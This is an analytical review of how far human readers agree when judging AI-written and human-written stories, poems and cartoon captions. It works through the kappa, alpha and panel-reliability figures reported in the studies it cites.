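Gurung and Lapata's κ of 0.21 is based on very few pairs. If their three readers had been forced to choose one chapter or the other, and each answer had been equally common, a κ of 0.20 would mean that all three agreed on 8 pairs out of 20. Three people tossing coins would all agree on 5 pairs on average, and on 8 or more about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval around 8 out of 20 is about 22% to 61%, which corresponds to a κ between −0.04 and 0.48, or from no agreement beyond chance to "moderate" agreement. These limits are approximate because the readers could also call a tie.

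Under the same assumptions, one more unanimous pair raises κ by 0.067, so the study's highest value (0.218, for creativity) and its lowest (0.060, for language) are only two or three pairs apart. Gurung and Lapata describe agreement across their questions as "fair", but four of the six values are below 0.20 and would count as "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale. Twenty pairs are too few to show which label is right.

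For the 500 pairs in Motwani and colleagues' study, the interval around 0.548 is narrower, roughly 0.48 to 0.61. It barely touches the interval for Gurung and Lapata's 20 pairs, so the difference between the two studies is probably real, though it could be much smaller than the gap between the published values.

Comparing more pairs of stories doesn't remove the uncertainty of having only three readers. The two members of Motwani and colleagues' panel who agreed least matched on 76.8% of story pairs, and the two who agreed most matched on 84.8%. If all three readers favoured the trained model about equally often, κ would be about 0.44 for the first two and 0.63 for the second two. A researcher who hired only the first two would have reported noticeably lower agreement than one who hired only the second two, even with 500 stories from each model.

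For the stitched stories, Pham and colleagues give intervals for the differences in score but not for α. A rough calculation, treating the 40 stories as independent, gives an α of 0.52 ± almost 0.2 for creativity and 0.81 ± about 0.1 for language use. For the planning program, we can't calculate an interval without the number of pairs, so the order of rivals with similar κ values, such as 0.60 and 0.59, means little.

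### Overall preference and single attributes

Two of the studies published agreement figures both for specific qualities, such as plot, and for which story is better overall. Neither gives much support to the idea that readers agree more about specific qualities. Overall verdicts might be expected to differ more because readers may give different weight to plot, style and everything else.

| Question | Gurung and Lapata, κ | Pham and colleagues, α | Pham and colleagues, average lead of stitched stories (7-point scale) |
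|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Characters | 0.10 | not asked | not asked |
| Creativity | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Development | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Language use | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Overall | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Overall preference ranks second of six for agreement in one study and third of five in the other (Pham and colleagues asked about overall interest). In both, it is about 0.06 above the average of the single attributes. That difference is well within the margin of error, but it may arise because readers giving an overall verdict can rely on whatever difference stands out in a particular pair, while readers asked about plot have to answer even if the plots are equally good.

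Readers agreed most about language in one study and least in the other, probably because of the texts they compared. Freely written Gemini prose is easy to tell apart from passages taken from many different books, and the stitched stories had their largest lead in language use. Gurung and Lapata's chapters all came from one model, and the two versions had almost the same share of unique words (32.7% and 31.8%). In their main evaluation, readers called 8 of the 20 pairs a tie for language but only 2 for plot.

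Here too, the size of the gap only partly explains how far people agree. In Pham and colleagues' study, plot had the smallest average lead, with an interval that includes zero (−0.20 to 0.61), yet agreement about plot was second highest. Creativity had six ties in Gurung and Lapata's main evaluation but the highest κ in their agreement test. These values are too uncertain to show that any attribute of fiction is generally easier to agree on than the others.

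Motwani and colleagues had three readers compare all 500 pairs overall and on six attributes, but they report κ only for the overall choice, so we can't tell how far the readers agreed on each attribute. The trained model won 70.5% of overall choices and from 61.5% (coherence) to 66.5% (creativity) of choices on single attributes, but these win rates don't measure agreement between readers.

### Scoring stories and choosing between them

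Many earlier studies asked anonymous crowd workers to score one story at a time. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer compared workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with English teachers. Unlike the teachers, the workers failed to distinguish stories by a language model from stories by people, but they did better when they saw the two together. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that averaging scores on a rating scale can reverse readers' real preferences.

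The later studies mostly show readers both stories at once, and several recruit people who write professionally. Gurung and Lapata ask readers to choose between stories instead of scoring them, citing evidence that relative judgments can be more reliable than absolute ones. Old and new agreement figures are harder to compare because the readers, the task and the quality of the machine-written stories all changed over the same few years.

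Some researchers still prefer scores to direct comparisons. Three readers in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) scored both stories in each of 50 pairs from 1 to 5 on qualities such as craft and originality. A model wrote one story in each pair after receiving all its instructions at once, and the same model wrote the other after receiving them one by one. In one task, the story had to be about an android on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive, and end with her finding a hidden room full of sleeping children.

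Singh and colleagues report "substantial inter-rater variability" in these scores. On average, though, stories from complete instructions scored 0.53 points higher for structure and coherence, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.74.

Scores can vary a lot even when preferences match. If a strict reader gives two stories 2 and 3, and a generous one gives them 4 and 5, both prefer the second story but they never give the same score. Singh and colleagues allowed for this by repeating their analysis with scores adjusted for each reader's strictness. They also ran a separate test in which readers said which story they preferred in each of 30 pairs. But only one person judged each pair, so the test can't show whether readers agree more when they choose than when they score.

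## Trained writers and general readers comparing fiction

Each of the small panels read different stories, so differences in their results could come from the readers or the texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same pairs of excerpts to people with and without training in creative writing. Agreement (κ) ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among the trained readers and from 0.08 to 0.26 among the general readers. Since both groups judged the same texts, the choice of texts can't explain why the trained readers agreed more. Training may help people notice qualities that others miss, or it may teach them to like the same things.

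### The same pairs, two groups of readers

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether AI models can imitate well-known authors. They hired 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in creative writing at a US university. The writers produced 150 excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and George Saunders. Each brief described the events of the scene and the author's style, and included 20 sample passages.

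The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same briefs. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on one author's complete works at a time.

Three of the 28 writers judged each pair of human and AI excerpts, and so did 19 or 21 general readers from a pool of 516 college graduates in the US and the UK. Readers didn't know where the excerpts came from and had to choose one. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also read the original author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. The March 2026 version of the study contains 10,920 choices.

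| Question | Experts choosing AI | Experts' κ | Experts' raw agreement | General readers choosing AI | General readers' κ | General readers' raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, ordinary prompting | 29% | 0.58 | 83% | 51% | 0.10 | 55% |
| Quality, ordinary prompting | 27% | 0.41 | 77% | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 0.54 | 82% | 80% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 0.67 | 84% | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

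Chakrabarty and colleagues published the shares and the κ values but not raw agreement, which depends on how they recorded the choices. They say in their supplement that they calculated Fleiss' kappa separately for each group, but not whether they recorded answers as "AI" and "human" or as "first" and "second".

The researchers appear to have recorded answers as "AI" and "human" rather than "first" and "second", and the raw agreement in the table assumes that they did. On style, general readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 80% of the time. However those votes were spread over the 90 pairs, two readers must have agreed at least 67% of the time. If answers had been recorded as "first" and "second", in an order fixed for each pair, κ would have been at least 0.33, but the published value is 0.26.

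On that assumption, when readers judged the fine-tuned model's style, experts agreed 82% of the time and general readers 77%. Their κ values were much further apart, at 0.54 for experts and 0.26 for general readers. So many general readers chose the AI excerpt that they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance.

### A clear majority with a kappa near zero

The lowest value in the table is the general readers' κ of 0.08 for quality under ordinary prompting. These readers clearly preferred AI text, so the low value does not mean they were guessing.

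General readers chose AI text over human text in 57.4% of 2,850 choices, a majority that would almost never occur if they were choosing at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues report this preference as an odds ratio of 1.82, which is the odds of AI text being chosen (1.35) divided by the odds of human text being chosen (0.74). It does not mean that AI text got 1.82 votes for every vote for human text, which would be a share of about 65%. Readers chose GPT-4o's text 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%.

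If 57% of general readers preferred the AI excerpt in each pair, two readers chosen at random would agree 51% of the time. κ would be 0 if the researchers recorded choices as "AI" and "human", and 0.02 if they recorded them as "first" and "second" in random order. Adding readers would give a more certain estimate of which text the majority prefers, but it would not change κ. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. If readers split 54% to 46% on every pair, two of them would agree 50.3% of the time.

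The actual κ of 0.08 is a little higher than in this example, so general readers also agreed slightly about which pairs were exceptions. If 19 people had chosen by coin toss for each of 150 pairs, κ would have fallen between about −0.01 and 0.01 95% of the time. We would expect a κ of 0.08 if the share choosing the AI excerpt typically varied between 43% and 71% from one pair to another.

Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the low κ. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the reasons for their choices. General readers recruited in the same way agreed 77% of the time about the fine-tuned model's style, so they could agree when the difference was plain to them.

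Despite the low κ, the average quality verdict of 19 general readers is almost as reliable as that of three experts (about 0.62 against 0.68, by the Spearman–Brown formula). About 24 general readers would match the three experts' reliability. The two groups would still reach different verdicts, because general readers leaned towards the AI excerpts while experts chose the human ones 73% of the time.

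### What changed after fine-tuning

Among experts, κ for quality rose from 0.41 under ordinary prompting to 0.67 after fine-tuning, while κ for style fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Raw agreement on quality rose only from 77% to 84%. Much of the rise in κ comes from its correction for chance agreement, which fell from 60% to 51% because experts' choices were lopsided under ordinary prompting and nearly even after fine-tuning.

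These figures imply that all three experts made the same choice on about 65% of pairs before fine-tuning and 76% after. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 11-point rise would run from about −1 to 23 points. The true interval is probably wider, because each fine-tuned excerpt appeared in three pairs. The fine-tuned pairs also covered only 30 of the 50 authors, so some of the change may come from the difference in authors. The fall in κ for style is too small to interpret.

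Experts' agreement on quality did not fall after fine-tuning. Under ordinary prompting, experts could have agreed simply because they all disliked the same AI mannerisms. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, and the higher it scored an excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts. If experts had shared only a dislike of recognisable AI prose, their agreement should have fallen sharply.

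Agreement also varied widely between authors. For each author whose work was used to fine-tune a model, experts made nine choices on each question and general readers made 63. On style, 71 of the 72 choices in the Roxane Gay comparisons favored the AI excerpt, but only 13 of 72 did in the Tony Tulathimutte comparisons. On quality, 67 of 72 choices favored the AI excerpt in the Cheryl Strayed comparisons, while those in the Kazuo Ishiguro comparisons split 35 to 37.

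### The reasons readers gave

Readers had to explain each choice in a few sentences, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed these explanations. Their study uses the same 28 experts and reports the same κ values for them, so it is not an independent check on how far experts agree. Its group of general readers is smaller, with 131 people, and their κ ranged from 0.07 to 0.22.

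In one scene written to imitate Tulathimutte, a man named Kant emails his family, friends and colleagues to come out as gay, and their mild replies leave him oddly disappointed. GPT-4o, given only the brief, compared Kant's possible subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the human version. Two complained about the tarot cards and two about the spaghetti.

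The fine-tuned model's version of the same scene was full of slang, digressions and internet references, and all three experts preferred it to the human one. One praised the conversational style as an "idiosyncratic narrative voice". The same style put off a general reader who saw the same two excerpts. This reader had to reread the AI version and chose the human one because it was clearer.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found this contrast throughout the explanations. General readers tended to choose writing that flowed well, seemed organised or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and discussed the narrator's perspective, imagery and sentence structure. Experts often singled out the same trait. For example, two objected to the same over-explaining in an imitation of Annie Ernaux, and two cited the same line about a blue pot in an imitation of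 Strayed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon don't report how often this happened, so these examples may make such agreement seem more common than it was.

The wording of the quality question probably influenced the reasons readers gave too. The researchers asked readers to consider coherence (how well ideas flow together) and fluency (natural and smooth writing), so general readers who praised flow were following instructions. Experts read the same instructions, and some also wrote about coherence and fluency, but they used other criteria too.

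The general readers' explanations also show that readers can share criteria and still disagree. Many of them valued flow and clarity, yet pairs of them agreed about quality only 55% of the time under ordinary prompting. They may have disagreed about which excerpt flowed better, or differed in how much they minded an awkward sentence in an otherwise interesting passage.

### Breaking expert judgment into separate questions

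An earlier project led by Chakrabarty, *Art or Artifice?* (2024), gave experts explicit criteria instead of asking for an overall choice. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes that project's method, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts an established psychological test of creative thinking into 14 pass-or-fail questions about a story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The experts applied it to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and to versions of them by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Claude model.

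Pass-or-fail tests make experts' standards easier to inspect, but they measure a different kind of agreement from a choice between two excerpts. If one expert passed a story on seven of the 14 questions and another passed it on the other seven, they would give it the same total score but disagree on every question.

Specific questions don't necessarily make experts agree, either. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) asked five literature scholars with doctorates to score six very short Spanish stories by human authors. When the scholars rated the credibility of one of an established author's two stories from 1 to 5, the average was 2.2 and the standard deviation 1.8, which fits scores of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. The study reports the highest agreement for this author's stories, but it measured agreement separately for each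 story. That can show whether the scholars gave their higher scores to the same questions, not whether they would have preferred the same story.

Gurung and Lapata's readers also worked in creative writing, but their agreement was only κ = 0.21. Expertise may increase agreement most when the texts differ in ways that readers are trained to look for.

### Sharper perception or shared taste

One reason to think trained writers notice more than general readers is that they cite particular lines to support their judgments, which another reader can check. A reader who has seen hundreds of drafts may recognise a stale metaphor that seems fresh to someone else. Knowing an author's work also helps. One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long, though Wallace is well known for long sentences.

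The style question is a useful test because readers can compare the excerpts with the original passage. Under ordinary prompting, experts largely agreed about which excerpt was closer to the original and general readers barely did, as expected if experts perceive style more sharply. The results after fine-tuning fit that explanation less well. A model trained on an author's complete works has a good chance of coming closer to that author's style than a writer with 20 sample passages. If it usually did, general readers identified the closer excerpt slightly more often than experts, since they chose the model's excerpt 80% of the time and experts chose it 74% of the time.

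There is also good reason to suspect that the experts had similar tastes. They were between 25 and 35 years old, lived in the United States and came from a few well-regarded programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after the experiment, and some said that MFA programmes make writers sound alike. One said that students arrive having read the same books and that the degree pushes them to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way". Another compared this effect to that of AI.

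Several of the experts' complaints match what writing programmes have traditionally taught. "Show, don't tell" was already a slogan in American programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, and experts in the study often marked excerpts down for explaining too much. Agreement among people who have all learned to avoid over-explaining is weak evidence that it is a fault, although it may well be one. Readers trained to admire direct explanation could agree just as strongly that it is a merit.

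A further objection is that the expert readers were the same small group who wrote the human excerpts, though none of them judged their own work. Loyalty to fellow writers could have increased their preference for human text under ordinary prompting, but it can't explain why they chose the AI excerpt more often than not after the models were fine-tuned.

Writing the excerpts could also have raised agreement by preparing the experts for the task. They had worked from the same kind of brief, read many sample passages and thought about what a good imitation required, while general readers had no such preparation. Experts also made about 51 choices each, compared with about 18 for a general reader, and earned $75 or more for every ten, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Because the experts had more preparation, practice and pay, the study can't isolate the effect of the degree.

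The experts' doubts about their choices also make the difference between the groups less clear. In interviews, the researchers showed them pairs in which they had preferred an AI excerpt. One expert admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and had perhaps chosen the easier text over the more original one. General readers explained their choices in a similar way.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that the difference in κ shows the importance of recruiting experts to assess writing. Recruiting experts makes sense for a magazine choosing stories or a researcher who can afford only three readers per pair, but it would be a poor way to predict what the public will enjoy. When the AI excerpts come from ordinary prompting, labels based on the experts' choices would usually mark the human excerpt as better written, while labels based on the general readers' choices would more often mark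 the AI one.

Testing experts from other traditions could help researchers distinguish sharper perception from shared taste. If editors of romance or crime fiction, or critics educated outside the United States, mostly made the same choices as the MFA readers, sharper perception would become the more likely explanation, whereas shared taste would be more likely if they agreed only with each other. Researchers could also show general readers the experts' reasons and let them choose again. Some might change their minds only out of deference, so a second group would need to read equally confident reasons for the opposite choice.

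## Poems: ratings, panels and the few pairwise studies

The study of trained and general readers was informative because both groups chose between the same pairs of excerpts. Poetry researchers rarely ask readers to do this. They usually show one poem at a time and ask readers to score it or to say whether a person or a computer wrote it. Few studies therefore directly measure how often two people pick the same poem as the better one, and most estimates have to start from scores.

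### Studies that put poems side by side

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, paired poems by people with poems by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), judges in the first of their studies preferred the human poem 57% of the time, and telling them which poem was human did not strengthen the preference. Like the average in LitBench's study of readers, the 57% is almost no evidence of how much the judges agreed with each other.

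Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *ByGPT5*, measured consistency between raters directly, but they asked narrower questions and not which poem was better. They tested programs that write four-line poems to a given rhyme scheme and metre. Four annotators compared the poems in sets of four by best–worst scaling, in which a rater picks the best and the worst of each set. Those two picks settle five of the six possible pairings, all except the middle two. They then divided the annotations into halves, scored the poems separately from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.77 for rhyme and 0.54 for how human the poems seemed. They suggest that human likeness may be the more subjective question, but the programs also differed less on it than on rhyme, which would lower the correlation anyway.

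WritingPreferenceBench also includes poems, but its creators report no agreement figure for them.

In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) built 16 pairs of stanzas that would have suited a direct comparison. They cut each Czech poem at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 for another stanza, and paired it with the poet's own next stanza. In Emanuel Frynta's "A Peacock", a man in a pub drinks five beers and nobody is surprised. In the model's continuation, people come to a beer hall in the evening to sing and drink to everyone. But none of the 126 readers saw both stanzas from any pair, so the study can't show which one they would have chosen.

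### Better, more poetic, or written by a person

Researchers can ask readers which of two poems is better, which has more of some poetic quality, or which one a person wrote. A reader may sensibly give a different answer to each question, so agreement on one is weak evidence of agreement on the others.

In a 2018 experiment that Marklová and colleagues review, crowd workers saw a human quatrain beside a computer's and tried to pick out the human one. They were right 74% of the time when the computer used a plain language model, but only 53% of the time when it had also learned rhyme and metre. Removing the metre component left the figure at 53%, so the workers seem to have relied on rhyme and largely ignored metre. A professor of English literature who rated quatrains from the same sources gave the program higher marks than the human poets for rhyme (4.4 against 4.1 out of 5), but much lower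 marks for readability (2.7 against 4.8) and emotion (2.9 against 4.4).

Language models have improved greatly since then, and readers in several recent studies did no better than chance at spotting their poems. In Marklová and colleagues' study, readers were right 45.8% of the time. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) gave 144 students at Japanese universities a mixture of prize-winning haiku and haiku by six language models. Each student read 12 poems, scored them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including overall liking, and guessed who wrote them. Accuracy ranged from 49% for the questionnaires with GPT-5's haiku to 67% for those with LLaMA-2's.

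The students' scores predicted what they would guess far better than whether the guess would be right. Given one poem that a student called human and another that a student called AI, a statistical model using the scores could tell which was which 79% of the time. It could tell a right guess from a wrong one 51% of the time. Students tended to guess that the haiku they liked were written by people. For some haiku, most readers made the same wrong guess.

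*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same link in data from Porter and Machery's 2024 experiment. According to *GPT Poetry*, a commentary on the experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five poems it produced for each, regardless of quality. In the reanalysed part of the experiment, 230 people scored ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale, even though the AI poems scored higher on average. Guesses about authorship therefore partly reflect taste, but they are a poor substitute for asking people which poems they like.

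The lowest agreement figures come from a study of authorship. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) collected 320 evaluations of 180 poems from 16 readers. Seven pairs of readers judged 20 poems per pair, and the two readers' classifications matched on 50 of the 140 poems (36%). Readers also rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each poem was to be AI-written according to five criteria, such as originality and literary devices. Exact matches on these ratings ranged from 21% to 27%, compared with the 20% expected if readers chose among the five options at random.

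Those figures should be read with caution. Biswas and colleagues give the share of human poems that readers misclassified as 83.33% in one place and 57.50% in another. They also regret not asking for an overall verdict on each poem, so they presumably derived the classifications from the five criteria. Thinking that a poem's originality points to a human author is also different from thinking that the poem is good.

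### Scores from two or three raters

Two recent studies of Arabic poetry report much higher agreement. *Shaer* (Abbas, Fakih and colleagues, 2026) compares four programs that write classical Arabic verse. Three of the researchers scored 20 poems from 1 to 5 without knowing which program wrote each one. For *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (Sadallah, Elozeiri and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with experience of Arabic poetry scored 400 poems by four models, also blind. The agreement measures are Krippendorff's α and quadratic-weighted κ.

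| Criterion | Abbas and colleagues, α | Lowest and highest program average | Sadallah and colleagues, κ | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.75 | 3.0 to 4.2 | 0.65 | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| Poetic quality | 0.76 | 2.4 to 4.3 | 0.59 | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| Coherence | 0.90 | 3.6 to 4.2 | 0.54 | 2.5 to 4.0 |
| Meaning | 0.76 | 3.1 to 4.1 | not asked | not asked |
| Following the request | not asked | not asked | 0.51 | 2.5 to 3.9 |

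Sadallah and colleagues report a κ of 0.57 across all criteria. They attribute the high κ for fluency to its being relatively objective, and the low κ for following the request to its being more subjective. The differences in κ could also reflect how far apart the models were, since the four criteria from their study in the table rank in the same order by κ as by the gap between the best and worst models. Two annotators who agreed only that one model was very poor and another competent would still show some agreement on every criterion, and the most where the models differ most. Four criteria are too few to show which explanation is right, but it would be odd if judging whether a poem follows its instructions were more subjective than judging its poetic quality.

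Abbas and colleagues' raters agreed most about coherence (the highest α), the quality on which the four programs differed least. Differences between programs therefore don't explain the results, and the raters must have agreed about which of a program's poems were coherent.

The raters probably agreed more because they were colleagues who had worked on the same project and because their rubric described every score. A 2 for coherence, for example, meant frequent changes of topic and weak unity. With such descriptions, raters know what to look for, and they can agree more easily on whether a poem fits a description than on which poem is better.

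Abbas and colleagues also selected the poems, taking the five from each program that AI judges had scored highest. The effect on α is hard to predict. Removing each program's failures, which are easy to agree about, should have lowered it, but the contrast between programs remained, since the five poems chosen from the weakest program still averaged only 2.4 for poetic quality. With only 20 poems, the estimates of α are also imprecise. Treating α as a correlation gives a rough 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.88 around a value of 0.75, and 0.81 to 0.96 around the 0.90 for coherence.

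### How averaging produces a reliable panel

Psychologists who study creativity often report reliabilities as high as these without giving judges a rubric. Many use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in the early 1980s. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules. Experts in the field score each work independently on a scale with at least three levels, without being told who made it or what creativity means. Panels have between two and 40 judges, with an average of around ten, and researchers average the judges' scores for each work. They consider a reliability of 0.7 acceptable and often report values from 0.7 to 0.9.

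These values describe panel reliability, which is how well the average of one group of judges would match the average of another such group. They do not describe how well one judge matches another. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single judge (roughly the correlation between two judges' scores), k is the number of judges, and R is the reliability of their average. With ten judges and an r of 0.2, R is 2 / 2.8, or 0.71.

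The formula works because averaging reduces the variation particular to each judge without reducing the variation they share. With a reliability of 0.2, a fifth of the variation in one judge's scores reflects differences between poems that all judges perceive, and the rest is particular to that judge. Averaging ten judges leaves the shared part at 0.2 but cuts the individual part from 0.8 to 0.08, so the shared part makes up 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, of what remains. With 36 judges, reliability reaches 0.9, even though agreement between any two judges is no higher than before.

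If a ten-judge panel has a reliability of 0.7, the reliability of a single judge is only 0.19, rising to 0.47 for a panel reliability of 0.9. The same calculation applies to Belouadi and Eger's correlations. If each half of the annotations came from two people, the correlation of 0.54 for human likeness implies a single-person reliability of about 0.37, and the 0.77 for rhyme implies about 0.63.

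*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines benchmarks for emotional writing in several languages. For one set of ratings, it reports a reliability of 0.116 for a single annotator and 0.282 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. Anyone comparing published reliabilities has to check whether each figure is for one annotator or for an average.

The formula also assumes that the judges are independent and that any new ones come from the same population. It does not distinguish lasting differences in taste among them from slips of attention. If two fifths of judges love rhyme and the rest find it childish, a large panel will give a very stable average that describes neither group's opinion.

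### Expert and novice judges

The Consensual Assessment Technique relies on experts, and Sawicki and colleagues cite evidence that judges need practical knowledge of the field. They also describe a 2015 study by Carolyn Lamb's team that used non-expert judges. The team collected 90 poems, taking 30 from *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, and 30 from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem. It took the other 30 from a beginners' section of an online forum, choosing poems that had received no positive feedback.

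The non-experts tended to rank the poems in the opposite order. Their judgments of quality had a correlation of −0.33 with the standing of the publication, compared with −0.35 for skill and −0.45 for effort. Only novelty had a clearly positive correlation, of 0.38. These readers seem to have recognised that the poems in *Poetry* were unusual, and liked them less.

Sawicki and colleagues treat the place of publication as the correct answer, comparing it to the standing of the journal in which a scientific paper appears. On that view, the non-experts were bad judges. But the place of publication reflects what editors chose, and editors of literary magazines may share tastes that most readers don't, much as graduates of writing programmes may share tastes in prose. The non-experts' averages also can't have been pure noise, because noise would not correlate with the place of publication in either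 direction. This suggests that the two groups wanted different things from a poem, rather than that the non-experts had no consistent preferences.

The published figures do not allow a fair comparison of how well experts and novices agree among themselves. The usual range of 0.7 to 0.9 is the reliability of expert panels' average ratings, on creative work of many kinds. The correlations from the 90 poems measure agreement between non-experts and editors rather than within either group. A fair comparison would need the single-judge reliability of each group on the same poems, because the reliability of an average depends on the size of the panel.

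### From scores to choices

A correlation between two readers' scores gives an estimate of how often they would choose the same poem. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, and that each reader would choose whichever poem they scored higher. For two poems drawn at random from the set, the probability that both readers choose the same one is

A = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians.

| Reliability of one judge | Two judges choose the same poem | Reliability of a ten-judge average | Two ten-judge panels choose the same poem |
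|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.99 | 95% |

The second row shows that a panel can have good reliability even when its judges often disagree. A panel with a reliability of 0.71 meets the usual standard, yet two of its members would choose the same poem only 56% of the time. For ten-judge panels with reliabilities in the range researchers often report for experts, the estimated agreement between two members runs from 56% to 66%.

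In Sadallah and colleagues' study, the two annotators' scores for poetic quality had a κ of 0.59, which implies that they would choose the same poem about 70% of the time. This is lower than the 80% given by the forced-choice formula, which doesn't apply to scores.

Even the 70% figure applies only to pairs drawn from all four models, many of which would match a poem by a good model with one by a poor model. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points (a plausible range on a five-point scale), removing the differences between models would leave a correlation of 0.1 to 0.4. The annotators would then agree 53% to 64% of the time when comparing two poems by the same model.

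Ratings can also understate how often readers would agree if they had to choose between two texts. The three annotators in *Two Emojis of Difference* gave average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so one was far more generous than the others. Their scores had correlations of about 0.17, but Krippendorff's α, which counts a difference in generosity as disagreement, was only 0.014. Generosity matters little when choosing between two texts, so the correlations are a better guide to agreement on choices. They imply 55% agreement, while α would wrongly suggest that the annotators agree only by chance.

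People do not always choose the work they scored higher. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the same annotators' ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial share of items. Its own study tested both methods on Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, scored 50 works of their type from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs of them. The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings matched. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. With five experts, these values correspond to average correlations between two experts of 0.74 and 0.62.

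Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons but received only one score per quality, which gave comparisons an advantage. Zhao and colleagues report that the difference persisted when they used the same number of judgments for both methods. It was also larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, so comparisons might help with poems too. But the 0.74 is for rankings built from hundreds of choices, and two experts could disagree about many single pairs and still produce similar rankings.

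The haiku study's scores could give a rough estimate of how often people agree when they compare poems. For each questionnaire, 12 students scored how much they liked the same 12 haiku, which makes 66 pairs of students and 66 pairs of poems. Counting how often two students scored the same haiku in a pair higher would measure agreement in liking, with no rubric or guess about the author. The count would still have to deal with ties, where a student gave both haiku the same score.

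## Jokes and cartoon captions

Humour researchers have a large supply of texts that the public has already ranked, which the poetry studies lack. Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. For several years readers could also rate those suggestions online, which produced a full ranking for each cartoon. A researcher can choose pairs of captions that are different distances apart in the ranking and see how agreement changes as the gap narrows.

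### Captions near and far apart

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, ran this test with five experts on the contest, a group of cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. One was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. The experts saw cartoons from 50 contests, with two pairs of captions for each, and picked the funnier caption in every pair. One pair set a caption from the very top of the ranking against the 1,000th, and the other set the 30th against the 300th. (The top caption is the 1st in the description of the test and the 10th in the table of results.)

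Published agreement among the experts fell from 77.28% for pairs of captions far apart in quality to 67.68% for close pairs, and Fleiss' κ fell from 0.364 to 0.230. This is better evidence of how the quality gap affects agreement than the story panels provide, because the experts, the cartoons and the task stayed the same. Each story study had its own readers, and stories that differed a lot in quality often differed in length or repetitiveness too.

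If every pair divided people in the same proportions, the published percentages of 77.28% and 67.68% would correspond to preference splits of about 87:13 and 80:20. But the published percentages are probably too high. When five people choose between two captions, their votes must split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives raw agreement of 100%, 60% or 40%. The average over 50 pairs must therefore be a multiple of 0.4%, and neither published percentage is.

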